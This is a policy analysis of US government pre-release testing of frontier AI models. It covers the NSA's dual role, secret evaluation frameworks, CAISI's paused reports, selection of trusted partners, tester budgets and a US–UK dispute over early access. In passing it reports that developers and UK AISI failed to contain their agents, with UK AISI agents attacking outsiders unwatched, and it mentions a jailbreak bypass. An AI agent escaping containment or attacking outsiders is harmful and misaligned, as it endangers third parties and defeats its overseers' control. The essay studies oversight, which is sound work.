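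Governments have lost comparable secrets before. The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

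AI testers have had accidents too, as UK AISI did in July 2026. But LawAI (2026), a legal research group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also announced serious failures to contain their agents that summer, so UK AISI doesn't look unusually careless.

Government testers may also add little to the risk of leaks that developers already accept. By June, Anthropic had about 160 organisations on its list for Mythos. Suppose each had a 0.1% chance of leaking its access in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month would be 14.8%, and adding three government agencies would raise it only to 15.0%. This comparison somewhat understates the risk from governments, because their version may have fewer safeguards and they get it first, before anyone has had time to fix the software flaws it could find.

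Keeping the model on the developer's servers removes most of the risk to the weights. Jailbreak reports need a separate rule because only the people who can fix the problem should see the details until they have fixed it. The White House learned of the Fable 5 bypass during a phone call about something else.

### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and its director decides which models cross it. The agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use a model that is good at hacking as well as measure its danger. It was already using one before Trump signed the order. Axios reported in April that the NSA had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

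A new model might find an unknown flaw in a popular router during its 30 days with the government. The NSA could tell the manufacturer, which would protect the router's owners, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a Windows flaw, for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

The conflict could also affect the threshold, because an agency that wants to see more models has a reason to set it low. Outsiders can't check whether it has done so because the threshold is secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also objects to an intelligence agency helping to decide which organisations get the most capable models early. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

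The best argument for the NSA's role is that few other organisations know as much about hacking. The agency also defends the government's own networks. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who has pressed the administration to let CAISI publish more, wants it to work with the NSA (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Designating a model as covered doesn't block its release, so a mistaken decision harms a developer less than it would under a licensing system.

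A government memorandum of June 6 bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This is weak protection against the conflict, because lawful spying creates it. A more useful rule would require the NSA to report every flaw that a model finds during a government test, perhaps with a short deadline. The reports could go to the clearinghouse that the executive order sets up for sharing information about vulnerabilities.

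### A framework that nobody outside can read

Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy: a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to classify the tests and the threshold, but a much weaker one for hiding the voluntary framework, which isn't classified and covers matters such as who reviews a model.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the framework's documents. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and the manipulation of AI. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*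 (The Information) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined in November to release key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

Hickok points out that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks car safety, it publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The administration could publish the framework's procedures while keeping the hacking tasks secret. Investigators with security clearances could then check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

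### CAISI's missing reports

CAISI had been publishing some of the government's results. On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later withheld the framework documents.

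Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Journal's account, reports that the instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The article also reports that some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

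Senator Budd asked the administration on June 30 to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that public findings help other researchers build better tests.

CAISI and UK AISI released their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause had at least one exception. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped.

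A test report can help attackers, for example by revealing which model gives the best advice about pathogens. CAISI could avoid most of this harm by leaving out the methods and waiting to publish until the developer has improved its safeguards. If it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, readers will get a biased view of which models are safe to use.

Secrecy also makes political interference harder to notice. Critics of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

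In August the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, removed its scientific integrity policy's commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators who complained were mainly worried about the census and economic statistics. But a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists NIST, which houses CAISI, among the bodies the department oversees, so the change presumably applies to CAISI too. None of this is evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. Restoring the old wording would be easy, and it would give staff a written rule to cite if somebody tried to alter one.

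### Who gets to be a trusted partner?

A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can repair its systems before criminals have the model, while a rival bank without early access has to wait. Early access is therefore worth a lot of money, and the executive order doesn't explain how an organisation can qualify for it.

Hickok warns that the order lets the administration "make winners and losers". The administration has let its view of a company affect other decisions. It pushed out Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April, after four days, because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Hickok quotes a post in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever".

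Anthropic has not been shut out entirely. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework, along with OpenAI and Google. Smaller developers seem to have more reason to complain, since most have had to learn about the final version from leaks.

There is no public proof that any organisation became a trusted partner as a favour, but outsiders would struggle to tell a fair selection from a corrupt one. When officials approved about 20 partners for GPT-5.6 in June, companies that missed out had no published standard they could use to check the decision.

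The government has reasons to keep its partners' names private. A list would show attackers where to look for a login, and officials may have to choose partners quickly when a launch is close. The government could still tell organisations the rules for selection and explain its decision to any it turns down.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a remedy for both the NSA's double role and the choice of partners. The proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would keep the classified benchmark but have experts outside the NSA check the work.

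Those experts would come from federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government under contract. Liu suggests several, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and part of the engineering group MITRE. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

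The Defense Department would designate the assessors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors check a service's security, and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

Such centres would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The NSA also sponsors one of the centres Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre could find technical mistakes in the agency's benchmark, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether the NSA was misusing its position. A centre with a different sponsor would be better. It should also be able to send its objections to Congress, because the NSA could otherwise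 ignore them without anyone knowing.

Liu admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That may be too optimistic for a test that lasts at most 30 days. If the assessor needs ten days, the agencies have only 20 left, and FedRAMP is not an encouraging model because its approvals have often taken many months.

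Most of the delay would disappear if the assessors checked the benchmark before a model arrived. They could try the tasks on public models, look for faulty scoring and agree in advance what result counts as crossing the threshold. After a launch, they could repeat a few of the NSA's decisions to see if the answers matched. A full check before release would catch more mistakes in time to correct them, but it should probably be limited to models with results near the threshold.

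Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means judging organisations by what they do. As a hypothetical example, an organisation might qualify if it runs a service that lives depend on and has staff who can repair the flaws a model finds. A large electricity company would pass. A rural hospital, one of the order's own examples of who should get help, would probably fail because it lacks the staff. The criteria would therefore need to let a contractor or CISA use the model on the hospital's behalf.

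This seems the easier half of the proposal to adopt, because it needs no new assessor and wouldn't delay a launch if NIST wrote the criteria in advance. Publishing the criteria wouldn't prevent favouritism by itself, but a rejected applicant could cite a specific criterion in a complaint.

### Too few testers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. LawAI puts UK AISI's budget at £66 million and says the institute has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. If an American tester cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's entire budget would cover 33 people, with nothing left for computers.

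CAISI has a large workload for an office of its size. If each of the five companies it has agreements with released six models a year, it would have 30 to test, and its budget would allow about $333,000 for each. That money would also have to cover its work on Chinese models and its research on better tests. Another laboratory trial with novices, at $1.9 million, would use almost a fifth of the budget.

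The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Chris Fall, who took over after Burns, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running CAISI as well. This turnover matters because companies' willingness to share secrets depends partly on personal trust.

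Other agencies have shortages too. When Trump signed the order, critics pointed out that his cost-cutting programme, DOGE, had made deep cuts to the government's security teams, and warned that the tests might offer only "performative reassurances", according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the cuts undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

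CAISI can make up for some of this by borrowing experts from other agencies and computing power from developers. The NSA also has far more money than CAISI. But borrowed staff have other jobs, and partnerships with private firms can bring conflicts of interest. For example, Meta, one of the developers that agreed to the government's framework, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

The obvious remedy is a larger and more predictable budget, which OpenAI has publicly supported. Britain's experience suggests that money helps a good deal but doesn't solve everything. UK AISI still ran out of time with Astra, and nobody there was watching when its agents began attacking outsiders in July. An overstretched tester can be worse than none if a company uses a hurried test to reassure customers.

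### The dispute over who tests first

UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it wants to see early, and in September 2026 that dependence led to a dispute between governments over access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The news prompted fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist".

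Anthropic's launch announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. The company had good reason to be careful, because the June export controls on Mythos 5 would have applied to most of UK AISI's staff. Even after the controls ended, a cautious company might have wanted the US government's approval before showing a British agency the next version.

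The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. The request became public on September 24. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official explained the request to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure US computer systems before the models went to partners.

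Britain wanted to keep the early access to models that companies had given UK AISI since its first year. British companies and hospitals use the same models as their American counterparts, so a warning after launch gives them less time to prepare. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The American position had some merit, because every extra organisation that holds a dangerous model before it is fixed is another place it could leak from. UK AISI had also just had a serious accident, though the administration doesn't seem to have given that as a reason. The administration also risked losing useful findings like those UK AISI had made about Astra and GPT-5.6, and British warnings about American models protect Americans too.

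The clearest loss was the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1. The institute may also have lost early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, though the companies haven't confirmed how they responded to the request. UK AISI's October 23 results do include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and both did well in its hacking simulations. But the results came after the launches, too late for Anthropic to delay either model if it had done badly.

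The administration changed its position in October. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times called this a softer stance on international safety work. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

It is unclear whether early testing has resumed. The reversal lets companies share models but doesn't require them to, and the Reuters story didn't mention any new test. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately replied to Reuters' questions. A published result from a British pre-launch test of a newer Anthropic or OpenAI model would be better evidence that testing has resumed than the policy change is.

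A written agreement on timing would make another dispute less likely. If the Americans took their full 30 days and UK AISI then took 20 working days, a launch would wait about 58 days, compared with 30 if both began on the same day. The two governments could still agree that a finding of extreme danger would pause the British test while the Americans secured their most important systems.

### Joint tests and Germany's new institute

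The American and British institutes have already tested a model at the same time. For o1 in 2024, each ran its own hacking tasks, and they published the results together. This gives the developer two different sets of tests in one testing period. It can also show when a result depends on the method, because two teams testing the same ability should otherwise get similar results.

Larger groups of institutes have practised on public models, which they can test without the developer's permission. In November 2024, for example, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the scores. Sharing methods requires much less trust than sharing an unreleased model. For a pre-release test, the developer would still have to agree to give each institute access.

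Germany is joining this network late. Its National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to set up an AI security institute, two years after Germany endorsed an international statement supporting such bodies. LawAI reports that a small core group was already working by early August and exchanging technical information with Britain, France and the EU AI Office. The government has not settled the institute's location, its long-term legal form or the full range of risks it will study. Proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to UK AISI's budget and far above CAISI's.

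For now, the German institute draws its staff and expertise from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which are both regulators. LawAI worries that this will make developers hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model. In principle, the network agency could use information a company had shared voluntarily to ask the European Commission to take action against that company under the AI Act. LawAI therefore suggests that the institute give the regulators only general findings about the risks of frontier AI, with nothing that identifies a developer. This would probably make companies more willing to cooperate, but a tester who found a serious breach of the law in one company's model might have to keep it from the officials who could act on it.
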